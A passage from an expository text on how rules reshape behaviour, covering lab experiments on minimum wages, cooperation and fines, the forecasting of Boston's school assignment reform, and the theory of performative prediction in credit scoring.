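If everyone cared only about money, workers would accept any wage they could get, and firms would pay almost nothing until the law made them pay 220. Theories in which people also care about fairness do better, because they predict decent wages even without a minimum. They also allow that a minimum could raise what workers demand, since a firm that has to pay 220 is not being generous by doing so. But they predict that demands and wages will return to their original levels once the minimum is removed.

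Wages averaged 188 before the minimum and 238 under it. After its removal they averaged 213, so half of the 50-point rise remained. The median reservation wage, the lowest a worker would accept, rose from 150 before the minimum to 200 after its removal. The mean rose only from 145 to 157, a statistically insignificant change, because the share of reservation wages below 30 also grew, from 10 to 17 per cent. So most workers seem to have become more demanding, while a minority became less so.

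The minimum wage of 220 also changed people's reservation wages, the lowest pay they would accept. Before the minimum, only 9 per cent of reservation wages were 220 or higher. With it in force, 49 per cent were above 220. Firms had to respond, and 93 per cent of the wages they paid were above the minimum.

An employment forecast can be wrong if it assumes that a minimum wage leaves workers' wage demands unchanged. Falk and colleagues give the example of three workers who would accept wages of 0, 10 and 100. A firm has to pay all its workers the same, so hiring two costs 20 and hiring three costs 300. The third worker adds 280 to the wage bill but brings in only 260, so the firm hires two. With a minimum wage of 220, two workers cost 440 and three cost 660, so the third adds only 220 and is worth hiring. But if the minimum leads the third worker to hold out for 240, three workers cost 720,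 the third again adds 280, and the firm still hires two. In the experiment, the average firm employed 2.1 workers before the minimum wage was introduced and 2.4 while it was in force. Falk and colleagues conclude that employment would have risen more if workers' demands had stayed the same. Removing the minimum wage hardly changed employment.

The design rules out several explanations. Incentives were identical before the minimum wage was introduced and after it was removed. Workers stated their terms before seeing an offer, so their best answer did not depend on what they expected the firm to pay. They also had little reason to build a reputation for toughness, since the computer reshuffled everyone each period. The remaining explanation is that people changed their minds about what was fair. Falk and colleagues suspect that workers came to feel entitled to the higher wage.

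They also ran two sessions in which 220 was only a recommendation that firms could ignore. This changed nobody's payoffs, yet average reservation wages rose from 115 to 154 and wages from 175 to 206. A good part of the minimum wage's effect therefore seems to come from people having the number in mind.

The "before" and "after" figures come from different sessions, and the "after" group had played 15 more periods. Practice probably doesn't explain the difference, since wages under the minimum averaged 238 in both orders. It is less certain that workers' demands explain all of the carry-over. Falk and colleagues calculated the most profitable wage for firms to offer, given what workers would accept. On average, that wage was only 7 points higher after the minimum than before it (20 points by the median), but actual wages were 25 points higher. Perhaps firms had also got used to paying more.

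Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. Falk and colleagues cite work by Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, who found that most American fast-food restaurants didn't use a legal option to pay teenagers less than a newly raised minimum wage. Of the managers who didn't use it, 62 per cent thought they could not attract qualified teenagers at the lower wage, although most of the restaurants had hired people for less than the new minimum before it took effect. *Great expectations*, a study of reservation wages (the lowest wages job seekers will accept) around a real minimum-wage reform, cites Falk and colleagues' experiment as the prominent exception to a general lack of data on them.

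A fairness model fitted to the first 15 periods could have described them correctly in every detail and still wrongly predicted 188 for the last 15. The problem here is with preferences, the part of behaviour that Lucas's successors wanted to treat as stable.

### Twenty minutes of cooperation

In Zurich, people carried a view about wages from one wage negotiation to the next. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, asked whether people would also carry habits from one kind of situation into another. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

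Their 96 subjects at Harvard played this game repeatedly, in one of two versions. In both, two cooperators earned 4 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. In the first version, each round had a 7 in 8 chance of leading to another with the same partner. A player who cheated a cooperative partner gained 1 extra point immediately but risked losing 3 points in each later round, of which there were seven on average. In the second version, cheating gained 2 points and the chance of another round was only 1 in 8, so the expected future loss was 3 × 1/7, or about 0.4 points. As intended, people mostly learned to cooperate in the long games and to defect in the short ones.

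After about 50 rounds, everyone played the same set of one-off games with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, a player receives 100 units and decides how many to give to someone who has no say. People who had played the long games gave 22.7 per cent, while the others gave 9.5 per cent. Peysakhovich and Rand had adjusted the starting sums so that the more generous group did not finish the first stage richer.

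The first stage changed what people expected of others, and it may also have changed what they wanted. When Peysakhovich and Rand asked how much of 150 units a trusted partner would send back, the first group guessed 48 and the second 33. In the dictator game, people don't need to guess what the recipient will do, but they might still have given more because they now believed that the others in the room were nice and deserved it. To check this, Peysakhovich and Rand ran the game online with 237 Americans and told them that the recipients had not taken part in the first stage. The gap was nearly as large, at 27.4 per cent against 16.5. Peysakhovich and Rand can't completely exclude an effect of beliefs, but a change in preferences, or at least in habits, looks more likely.

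The argument for habits is based on differences in how people responded. Everyone answered three trick questions, each with an answer that seemed obvious but was wrong. The first stage had a clear effect on the 65 people who got at least one question wrong and no significant effect on the 31 who got them all right. Thirty-one is a small group, but the same pattern appeared in a different behaviour in a second experiment with 122 subjects. In that experiment, people from the long games were more willing to pay to punish a stranger's selfishness.

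Neither experiment had a neutral group, so the results can't show whether the long games made people kinder, the short games made them meaner, or both. Peysakhovich and Rand assigned the two versions by session, and the first experiment had only six sessions, so one unusual session could have affected the result.

### The fine or the company

A person who lives under a rule that enforces cooperation also meets many cooperative people, and either the rule or the people could affect how that person behaves later. *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2018) separated the two effects by randomising the rule. Subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one partner after another, and before each match a computer decided, with even odds, whether defectors would pay a fine in that match. Each subject therefore had their own random history of fines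 and partners. The analysis uses 325 opening moves from late in the experiment, when subjects understood the game.

A fine in force raised cooperation by about 36 percentage points, and a fine from the previous match, which no longer applied, raised it by about 5. Once Galbiati and colleagues accounted for whether the previous partner had cooperated, the old fine's effect fell to about 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero, while having had a cooperative partner raised cooperation by 13 points. Multiplying the fine's effect on the partner by the partner's effect on the next match (0.36 × 0.13) gives about 5 points, which matches the old fine's original effect. So people seem to have responded to how their previous partners had treated them, and the old fine mattered because it had made those partners more likely to cooperate.

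This leads Galbiati and colleagues to predict a snowball effect, in which a fine makes one person cooperate, that person's partner then cooperates with somebody else, and so on. They found that people cooperated about 5.6 points more if their last partner had faced a fine in the match before that. They attribute this to the partner's own cooperation, because the effect is no longer statistically significant once they control for that cooperation. But the estimate only drops from 5.6 to 4.4, with a standard error of 2.8 in both cases, so there is no clear evidence about where the effect comes from. It is also much larger than the arithmetic above would suggest, since multiplying a 5-point change in the partner's cooperation by 0.13 gives less than 1 point.

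People who have just met a cooperator may cooperate to return a kindness, or because they have learned that cooperators are more common than they thought. Learning seems to matter more at the start. Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2021), in *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law*, found that past fines reduced cooperation in the early games. A partner who cooperates under threat of a fine has shown little about what they would do without one, and people seem to allow for this. In the same study, meeting someone who cooperated without a fine raised later cooperation by 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent after meeting someone who cooperated under a fine.

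### A rule in one game changes another

Most rules cover only part of what people do. A tax office can check wages easily but has to trust people about cash. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, recreated this situation with two public goods games. Groups of four played both at once for 20 periods, with 20 points to contribute or keep in each game. Contributions were doubled and split equally among the four, so each point returned half a point to its giver. In some groups, one game had a minimum contribution, and anyone who gave less lost all their income from that game for the period. The other game had no rule, and comparison groups had no rule in either game.

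The minimum strongly raised contributions in the game where it applied, and raised them in the free game by 30 to 40 per cent as much. A designer who measured only the regulated game would have missed a substantial part of the benefit, and a model of human behaviour trained on one game at a time could not have represented the spillover between games.

After the 20 periods, everyone played one game without a rule with the same partners, then another with strangers. People from groups that had had a required minimum gave more in both games. To find out why, Engl and colleagues separately measured how much people expected others to give and how willing they were to match it. They did this before the 20 periods, directly afterwards, and again with strangers. Both measures were higher in the groups that had had a rule. Nobody had played with the strangers before, so people must have generalised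 from their old partners.

In some groups the members set the minimum by unanimous vote. In these groups the effect on the free game, measured against the comparison group, grew over time, but it stayed flat where the experimenters imposed the full 20 points from the start. The growth seems to have come from raising the minimum gradually rather than from voting. The groups that voted tended to raise their minimum over time, and when Engl and colleagues imposed the same rising minimum on new groups that had no vote, the effect grew there too. It didn't grow in other groups that could vote only on a minimum of 0 or 20. Two designers who arrive at the same minimum could therefore get different behaviour, depending on how fast they raised it.

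### Results that don't fit

The day-care fine in Haifa left people behaving less considerately after it was removed, whereas the minimum contribution in Engl and colleagues' experiment left them behaving more considerately. People may simply have kept up the behaviour they had fallen into under each rule, whatever its designer had intended, which would be a simpler explanation than crowding out in one case and its opposite in the other. The fine failed to stop parents being late, and they went on being late once it was gone, while the minimum contribution did get people to give, and they continued afterwards. People also kept up the behaviour they had fallen into under Falk and colleagues' minimum wage.

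Some experiments don't fit this pattern, including Galbiati and colleagues' early games and others that Peysakhovich and Rand list. Iris Bohnet and Steffen Huck found in 2004 that people trusted each other equally in a one-off game whether they had previously played with a regular partner or a series of strangers. They also found some evidence that experience of a reputation system reduced trust afterwards. In 2007 Bohnet and Yael Baytelman found that communication, punishment and repeated play all increased trust, but almost entirely by changing what people expected of each other. If anything, people became less willing to trust for its own sake. David Cooper and Carol Stockman found in 2011 that experience under different rules had little effect on later contributions to a group project, and any effect was very brief.

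It is also unclear how long carry-over lasts. Gneezy and Rustichini watched for four weeks after cancelling the fine, Falk and colleagues for 15 periods, and Peysakhovich and Rand for a handful of decisions directly after the first stage. When people can see the consequences of a new rule round after round, they often adjust fast. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two experiments that moved people from a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation paid to one in which it didn't. Cooperation fell sharply in the first round after the switch, then declined a little further to almost nothing.

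Brief carry-over can still have a lasting effect if a group can settle into more than one stable pattern. Peysakhovich and Rand point to experiments by Jordi Brandts and David Cooper, in which players do best by matching one another's effort and a temporary push can permanently move a group to a new level. If the Haifa centres worked the same way, parents could have forgotten the fine within a month and still kept arriving late because so many other parents were late by then.

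## Boston's school assignment reform, forecast before it happened

Every explanation of the Haifa fine came after parents had responded to it, so it is hard to tell which is right. A forecast published before a rule changes is a harder test of a model of human behaviour, because nobody can adjust the model to fit the result. Pathak and Shi (2014) published such forecasts in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* for Boston, which was about to change how it assigns children to public schools. The forecasts came out in January 2014, and families had until the 31st to submit their choices under the new rule.

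### How Boston assigned places

Each winter, Boston families send the city a ranked list of schools. Until 2013 the city had three zones with 25 to 30 elementary schools each. A family could list any school in its own zone, any school within a mile of home, and a few schools open to the whole city. If a school had too many applicants, children already enrolled there came first, then those with a sibling there, then everyone else, and a lottery number broke ties. For half the places, children who lived within a mile also had priority.

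Since 2005 Boston has matched children to schools with a procedure called deferred acceptance. Every child first applies to the school at the top of their list. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. Each school then compares its new applicants with the children it has provisionally kept, and may reject some of the children it had kept. This continues until no rejected child has a school left to try.

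Because no place is final until the end, a child rejected by a popular first choice competes for the second choice on the same terms as children who put it first. So a family can't gain by hiding what it wants. This makes the lists much more useful for forecasting, because lists tailored to the old rule would be a poor guide to what families would choose under a new one.

### A different menu for every address

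Boston's mayor, Thomas Menino, wanted children to go to school closer to home, partly to save money on buses. The city proposed dividing Boston into more, smaller zones, and residents widely criticised the idea. After a year of debate and after seeing forecasts by Pathak and Shi, the city adopted the Home-Based plan, which Shi had devised.

The plan replaced the zones with a separate menu of schools for each home address. The city sorted schools into tiers by test results. A family could choose any school within a mile, the two closest in Tier 1, the four closest in Tiers 1 and 2, the six closest in Tiers 1 to 3, and a few others. The average applicant for K1, the year before compulsory kindergarten, kept about nine schools from the old menu, gained two or three and lost 16. The city also stopped giving applicants priority at schools within a mile of their home.

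Many families would have to change their lists, since about a third of the schools that K1 applicants had put in their top five in 2013 would no longer have been open to them. They might also change their minds about the schools that remained. A city website now showed each family its menu, with every school's tier, and an earlier experiment in Charlotte, North Carolina, had found that how a district presents information can sway parents' choices.

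### A checklist and two models of what families value

Pathak and Shi compared three models of how families rank schools. The simplest, which they call the lexicographic model, is a checklist. It assumes that a child already at a school ranks it first, followed by any school a sibling attends. Children learning English rank programmes for English learners next. After that, everyone prefers a better tier and, within a tier, a shorter walk. The checklist has no numbers to estimate, and consultants working for the city had used something similar.

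The second was a logit model, which estimates how much families value each feature of a school. The value of school j to child i is

u_ij = δ_j + β·x_ij + ε_ij

Here δ_j is the school's general appeal, x_ij lists measured features such as the distance from home, β contains the weight on each feature, and ε_ij is the part of the child's taste that the data don't show. Write v_ij for the value without ε_ij. Under the standard assumption about how ε varies, the probability that child i puts school j first is

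exp(v_ij) / (sum of exp(v_ik) over every school k on the menu)

The new rule changes which schools a family can choose from, but the model assumes that δ and β stay the same, so they serve as the stable part of behaviour that Lucas's successors looked for. In a simple version fitted to 2012 choices, each extra mile lowers a school's value to a family by 0.395. If two schools are otherwise identical and one is a mile closer, a family prefers the closer one about 60 per cent of the time. Having a sibling at a school offsets 5.4 miles of extra distance.

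Suppose a family has a 50 per cent chance of putting school A first, 30 per cent for B and 20 per cent for C. If the city removes A, the logit model predicts 60 per cent for B and 40 per cent for C, because it keeps the ratio between them at three to two. That prediction is unrealistic if most people who like A like it for its test scores and C has good scores too. The third model, a mixed logit, lets the weights differ between families, so someone who loses one high-scoring school is more likely to pick another.

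Pathak and Shi finished the forecasts from the checklist and the plain logit before the deadline. The mixed logit took too long to compute, so they published its specification first and added its forecasts later. They forecast who would apply by projecting from the applicants of 2010 to 2013. For each model, they simulated the applicants and their lists 1,000 times and ran the city's matching procedure each time.

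### How the forecasts did

Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, compared the forecasts with what happened on three outcomes in each of 14 neighbourhoods. The first, "access", is the chance that a child would get into a Tier 1 or Tier 2 school if the family ranked all such schools first. The other two are the average walking distance to the assigned school and the number of children left without a place after the first round. Pathak and Shi had expected the logit models to beat the checklist, based on a trial run that used 2012 data to forecast 2013.

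The table shows an error score combined across the 14 neighbourhoods, and lower scores are better. K2 is the compulsory kindergarten year. The mixed logit scored almost the same as the plain logit throughout.

| Outcome | Checklist, original forecast | Logit, original forecast | Checklist, actual applicants | Logit, actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, K1 (%) | 26 | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| Access, K2 (%) | 13 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
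| Distance, K1 (miles) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Distance, K2 (miles) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Unassigned, K1 (children) | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| Unassigned, K2 (children) | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 |

In the original forecasts, the logit model clearly did better for K1, but for K2 the checklist did slightly better on two of the three outcomes. The logit model's ranges for K2 were also far too narrow. Its range for the number of unassigned children should have contained the true number 95 per cent of the time, but did so in only two of the 14 neighbourhoods.

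### The wrong applicants

The last two columns of the table give the results after Pathak and Shi replaced the projected applicants with the children who actually applied, but kept the preferences estimated before the reform. The logit model now predicted every outcome better than the checklist did, though only narrowly for the number of unassigned children.

Pathak and Shi had expected 1,482 children to move up into K2 from the year below and 2,196 new K2 applicants, but the actual numbers were 2,051 and 1,875. They had also expected 31 per cent of K2 applicants to be eligible for English-learner programmes, but only 15 per cent were. They had misunderstood how the city records children who move up a grade, and the staff they worked with did not know that a separate office had changed the language test.

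For K1 they also tried the reverse, using families' real lists but the projected number of applicants from each neighbourhood. The error score for unassigned children was 22, the same as in the original forecast, so knowing exactly what families wanted would not have improved the score.

The data can't show whether the shortage of new applicants arose because there were fewer children of the right age or because more families chose charter, private or suburban schools. If the shorter menus drove some families away, the new rule caused part of the error in forecasting who would apply. The models could not have predicted this effect, because they covered only the choice between Boston's public schools.

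The checklist did well with K2 by luck, because its errors about preferences offset the errors about who applied. When Pathak and Shi corrected the errors about who applied, the checklist's error score for access rose from 13 to 22. Someone who saw only the original forecasts might have concluded that the checklist described K2 families at least as well as the logit model did.

### How stable the preferences were

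To see whether families had changed what they valued, Pathak and Shi refitted the logit model to the 2014 lists. This barely changed any of the six error scores. The refitted model still predicted the wrong first choice for 49 per cent of K1 children, compared with 54 per cent for the old one. Most of that error therefore comes from tastes that the model doesn't capture under either rule, and only a little from a change in behaviour.

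The tier labels had little effect either. According to the checklist, more than half of children should have put a Tier 1 school first. Fewer than 35 per cent did, and for K1 the share was no higher than the logit model had predicted.

Preferences shifted somewhat, and some of the changes in the weights were statistically significant. The extra value of a school within a mile fell from 0.40 to 0.13. In their forecasting report, Pathak and Shi had suggested that some families might rank nearby schools too high because they mistakenly thought the old priority made this worthwhile. The reform removed that priority, so the fall is consistent with their suggestion. The evidence is weak because the weight on distance grew at the same time and may account for some of the fall. Still, an estimated preference may partly be a response to the old rule.

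### Would Boston have picked another plan?

A designer can live with errors in a forecast if they don't change which rule looks best. Nobody can observe how the rejected plans would have worked, so Pathak and Shi used the logit model fitted to the 2014 lists, with the 2014 applicants, as their reference. They then compared eight plans two at a time. With preferences from before the reform but the right applicants, the model disagreed with the reference about which plan was better in 5 per cent of comparisons. With applicants from before the reform as well, it disagreed in 16 per cent. The checklist disagreed in 32 per cent, and coin tosses would have disagreed in half. (The comparison favours the logit model, since the reference is a logit model too.)

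In Allston-Brighton, the forecast from 2013 data put K1 children's chance of a place in a good school at 96 per cent under the adopted plan and 94 or 95 per cent under a plan with six zones. The reference figures were 78 and 87 per cent. The forecast overestimated the chances under both plans, but by much more under the adopted one, as one would expect from Smith and Winkler's argument about picking the highest estimate. This is only one neighbourhood, and the city weighed many other things, but Pathak and Shi accept that a better forecast of who would apply might have led Boston to choose differently.

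### A new railway and a school subsidy

The best-known earlier test of this kind involved BART, the rail system that opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1970s. The economist Daniel McFadden, who developed the logit model for such choices, surveyed commuters before the trains ran and interviewed them again in 1975. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the official forecast was for about 15 per cent of trips to work to be on BART. His team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure was 6.2. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART's planners had also expected 258,500 riders in 1975 but got 131,400.

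McFadden admits that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus. Another Berkeley test shows how easily the forecast could have been wrong. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, fitted a logit model to data on 771 commuters from before BART opened. The model predicted that BART would carry 12.3 per cent of commuters in a later sample, but it carried 6.8 per cent. The model expected 7.5 per cent to walk to the station and only 0.6 per cent did, which accounts for the whole excess. It slightly underestimated how many would reach BART by car or bus.

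Train's tentative explanation is that the data on walking times were faulty and that walking to BART differed from walking to earlier forms of transport in some way the old data could not show. Two logit models, both fitted to commuters from before BART, thus gave forecasts that differed by a factor of two. A close match between forecast and outcome means little if researchers can choose between such models after they know the outcome, so it matters that Pathak and Shi committed to theirs beforehand.

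Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used a different safeguard in 2006. Mexico had introduced a subsidy for sending children to school as a randomised experiment, with a control group of families who did not receive it. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions about schooling and fertility to the control group alone, then used it to predict the subsidy's effects. Pathak and Shi report that the predictions tracked the effects measured in the experiment.

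The subsidy was zero in every record used to fit the model, but researchers can estimate how families weigh money against schooling from differences in the wages children give up to attend school. The model then treats a peso of subsidy like a peso of lost wages. This relies on separability, the assumption that a payment doesn't change a family's other motives, and the Mexican result suggests that the assumption was roughly right there. That result is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance because, as Pathak and Shi point out, researchers who already have the outcomes can try several models and report the one that matches.

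### What made Boston easier to predict

BART gave commuters a new option, whereas Boston's reform mostly removed options. About 90 per cent of the schools that K1 applicants put in their top five in 2014 would also have been open to them under the old rule. Even when a school was new to one family's menu, other families had been ranking it for years, so the model already had an estimate of its general appeal. Although the reform removed many schools from families' menus, the model had to predict few choices that were unlike those in its training data.

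Families also had no reason to misreport their preferences under either rule. When people can gain by adapting to a rule, as they can with a tax or a credit score, the old records show which behaviour benefited them under the old rule, and a forecaster has to work out which behaviour will benefit them under the new one.

Finally, the test covered only the first year. The logit model predicts choices partly from a school's test scores and racial make-up, which in 2014 still depended mostly on older children whom the city had assigned under the old rule. The new rule gradually changes who attends each school, and so changes the options for later families. Because a family's menu of schools now depends on its exact address, some parents may also move to get a better one. Few could have done so in the months between the city's decision and the first deadline.

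## Credit scoring and the theory of performative prediction

Unlike families under Boston's assignment rule, people who want a loan can gain by adapting to a credit score. If a bank gives worse scores to people with many credit cards, some applicants will cancel a card or two before they apply. They will look safer without being any more likely to repay. The bank's old records come from a time when nobody had this reason to cancel a card.

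*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the theory, uses lending as its main example. In this example, θ stands for the weights in the bank's scoring formula. D(θ) is the distribution of applicants' records once the bank uses that formula, including both their features and whether they repaid.

A score can also affect repayment directly. If the bank predicts that a customer is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) suggests that the bank could deal with this by predicting separately for each interest rate. The paper considers applicants who change their own features a harder problem, because they break the link between features and repayment that the bank learned from its records.

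### Stable and optimal scores

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a penalty for how badly formula θ predicts record z. The performative risk of a formula is its average loss on the records that it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θ)

The formula both makes the predictions and shapes the records. A formula is performatively optimal if no other formula has a lower PR(θ).

Banks usually collect records under the current formula, fit the best formula to those records, adopt it and start again. Each round of this retraining ignores how the new formula may change borrowers' behaviour. If refitting returns the same formula, that formula is performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the behaviour it produces.

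A bank can check whether its scoring formula is stable by refitting it, but this doesn't show whether the formula is optimal, because the bank's records don't show how applicants would behave under other formulas. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because the data a bank collects there give it no reason to change its formula.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which we can turn into a very simple bank. Let X be +1 for applicants who rent their home and −1 for those who own it, and let Y be 1 if an applicant defaults. The bank predicts a default probability of 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The true probability is

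1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is half the difference between renters' and owners' default rates when the bank treats them alike, and ε is how strongly predictions push default rates in the direction predicted. Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. If the bank starts with θ = 0, it predicts a 50 per cent default rate for everyone, but 60 per cent of renters default. The bank refits and gets θ = 0.1. It now charges renters more, so 62.5 per cent of them default, and the next refit gives θ = 0.125. Each new θ equals 0.1 plus 0.25 times the old one.

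| Formula | θ | Predicted default, renters | Actual default, renters | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.2500 |
| Round 1 | 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Round 2 | 0.125 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 0.2328 |
| Round 3 | 0.131 | 63.1% | 63.3% | 0.2324 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.2 | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

In general the stable value is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). The optimal formula has the lower loss even though it estimates the default rate less accurately, predicting that 70 per cent of renters will default when only 65 per cent do. Squared error is the sum of two parts, the squared gap between the prediction and the true rate, and the unpredictability that remains even if the predicted rate is exactly right. At the stable point these are 0 and 0.2322, and at the optimum they are 0.0025 and 0.2275. By exaggerating the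 difference in risk between the groups, the bank raises renters' defaults and lowers owners', which makes both groups easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) show that steering is typical when predictions are self-fulfilling. Minimising performative risk then gives biased predictions and pushes outcomes towards the extremes. In the example, the optimal formula causes about 17 more defaults per thousand renters than the stable one. It is optimal only by the bank's own measure, and here the bank scores better on that measure by causing some of its customers to default.

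### When retraining settles

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast defeats itself, because people act on it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that this need not happen. Suppose a pollster publishes a candidate's expected share of the vote, and the actual share depends on the published figure. Both shares lie between 0 and 1. If the actual share changes continuously with the published one, a graph of one against the other must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, and a forecast at that point comes true.

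A performatively stable formula is a similar fixed point, but its existence doesn't mean that retraining will reach it. Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition that uses three constants:

- ε is the sensitivity of D(θ), or how far people's records move when the formula changes. Formally, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between the distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the records in one to turn it into the other.
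- β is how much the records affect the fit. If a record moves by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises as θ moves away from its best value.

Retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting formula if ε is less than γ/β. Changing the formula by one unit moves the records by up to ε, which changes the slope of the loss by up to εβ and moves the best formula by up to εβ/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one under this condition. In the renters example, each round leaves a quarter of the remaining distance.

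The bank can raise γ by adding a penalty for large weights, though it can't make its applicants less responsive. The penalty makes the formula fit any given set of records slightly worse, but the formula then changes less from round to round.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions fails. In their simplest example, a small change in the prediction can cause an abrupt change in behaviour. For instance, an app might predict the probability of a traffic jam on a road. If it predicts at least 1/2, every driver avoids the road and it stays clear, but if it predicts less, every driver takes the road and it jams. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 0 and 1 forever, and no stable prediction exists.

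A further theorem limits how far a stable formula can be from an optimal one:

distance between θ_PS and θ_PO ≤ 2Lε/γ

θ_PS is the stable formula, θ_PO is the optimal one, and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a record moves. If people respond weakly, retraining therefore ends close to the best formula. If they respond strongly, it may converge to a very bad one. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, give a version of the coin with μ = 0, so that the two groups differ only if the bank treats them differently. For any ε between 0.5 and 1, retraining converges to θ = 0, which has the highest performative risk of all. With ε = 0.8, for example, its loss is 0.25. A bank that set θ = 0.5 would predict that every renter defaults and no owner does. It would be right about 90 per cent of each group, with a loss of 0.10. (The renters would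 surely prefer the stable formula.)

### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation of a bank, using data on 18,357 people from a public credit dataset. The data included ten features for each person, and about 45 per cent of the people had defaulted. Applicants in the simulation could change three of the features: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans.

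An applicant who changes a feature from x to x′ gains θ(x − x′) from the lower predicted risk and pays a cost of (x′ − x)²/(2ε). The gain minus the cost is greatest at

x′ = x − εθ

So a larger ε means that features are cheaper to change. The changes did not affect whether anybody repaid.

Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and failed to converge for large ones. Only one of the values, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. At that value, applicants facing a weight of 0.5 would shift the feature by 0.005 of a standard deviation, which is hardly any gaming. The guarantee is therefore very cautious, and a bank whose applicants respond noticeably may have to test for itself whether retraining converges.

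The simulation combined real people's records with an invented response to the formula, so it tests the mathematics and not how borrowers behave. In the simulation, everyone also shifts a given feature by the same amount, so the ranking of applicants under the current formula stays the same and the bank simply underestimates everyone's risk. Real applicants differ in how easily they can cancel a card or move a debt, so a real formula may favour whoever is best at gaming it.

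### What old records cannot reveal

A bank can retrain without knowing how people respond to its formula, but it needs to know this to find the optimal formula. Suppose our bank has used θ = 0.1 for years and knows precisely that 62.5 per cent of renters default. Any μ and ε for which μ + 0.1ε = 0.125 would produce these records.

| μ | ε | Renters who default at θ = 0.1 | Optimal θ |
|---|---|---|---|
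| 0.125 | 0 | 62.5% | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.2 |
| 0.09 | 0.35 | 62.5% | 0.3 |

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove a general version of this in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. If a fixed formula computes every prediction from a person's features, nobody can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features, however many records they have. In Haifa, likewise, the amount of the fine and whether there had ever been one had always changed together.

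The usual remedy is to add some randomness to the predictions. If two people with the same features receive different predictions, the difference in what they do next shows the effect of the prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on 200,000 American census records, to which they added simulated responses. They trained a model to predict outcomes from people's features and the predictions those people had received. When those predictions came from a simple fixed formula, the model did worse under a new formula than a model trained on features alone. When they added random noise to the predictions, the same method did about as well as a model trained on data from the new formula.

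Randomisation reveals the effect of a prediction only if the old system sometimes gave that prediction to similar people. With 5,000 records, errors grew as the new formula moved further from the old one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a formula gradually, which is similar to Leeper and Zha's advice to central banks.

Regulators don't allow a lender to set interest rates at random. But if the lender has a cut-off, it can compare applicants just above and just below it, who are nearly alike but get different treatment. This gives the effect only for people near the cut-off, unless the effect is the same for everybody. A bank that has retrained its model a few times may also have useful records. In the renters example, 60 per cent defaulted at θ = 0 and 62.5 per cent at θ = 0.1, from which the bank can calculate that ε is 0.25. This works only if the bank recorded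 which formula was in force and nothing else changed in between.

People who game a credit score respond to its formula, whatever score they happen to receive. For example, they cancel a card because of how the formula treats cards. A designer therefore can't measure gaming from noise in individual predictions, and has to give different people different formulas, as researchers did in a field test in Kenya.

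The same problem arises in financial markets, where traders act on forecasts and their trades move prices. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) proves that price records from before anyone traded on a forecast can't show how accurate it will be afterwards. Comparing two forecasts on those records can also rank them in the wrong order. In Schmitt's example, a signal predicts the next price change except for some noise, and traders who act on the signal push the price against it. On past data, a forecast that uses the full signal has an average squared error of 0.25, and a cautious one that uses a quarter of it has an error of 0.81. The cautious forecast becomes more accurate than the full one once adoption passes about 0.44 on Schmitt's scale. At an adoption of 1, the errors are 2.07 for the full forecast and 0.42 for the cautious one.

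Schmitt also shows that randomised trades turn the problem into ordinary regression, whose error shrinks as data accumulates. The result covers only the short run and assumes that prices respond in proportion to trades. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse another weakness of small trials, a worst case in which the people in a sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite.

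### Searching with a wrong model of the response

Even with randomised data, a designer has to choose some model of how people respond, and the model will be partly wrong. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, ask how much this matters. In their procedure, the designer tries a varied set of rules, fits a model of the response and picks the rule that does best on the model. They prove that

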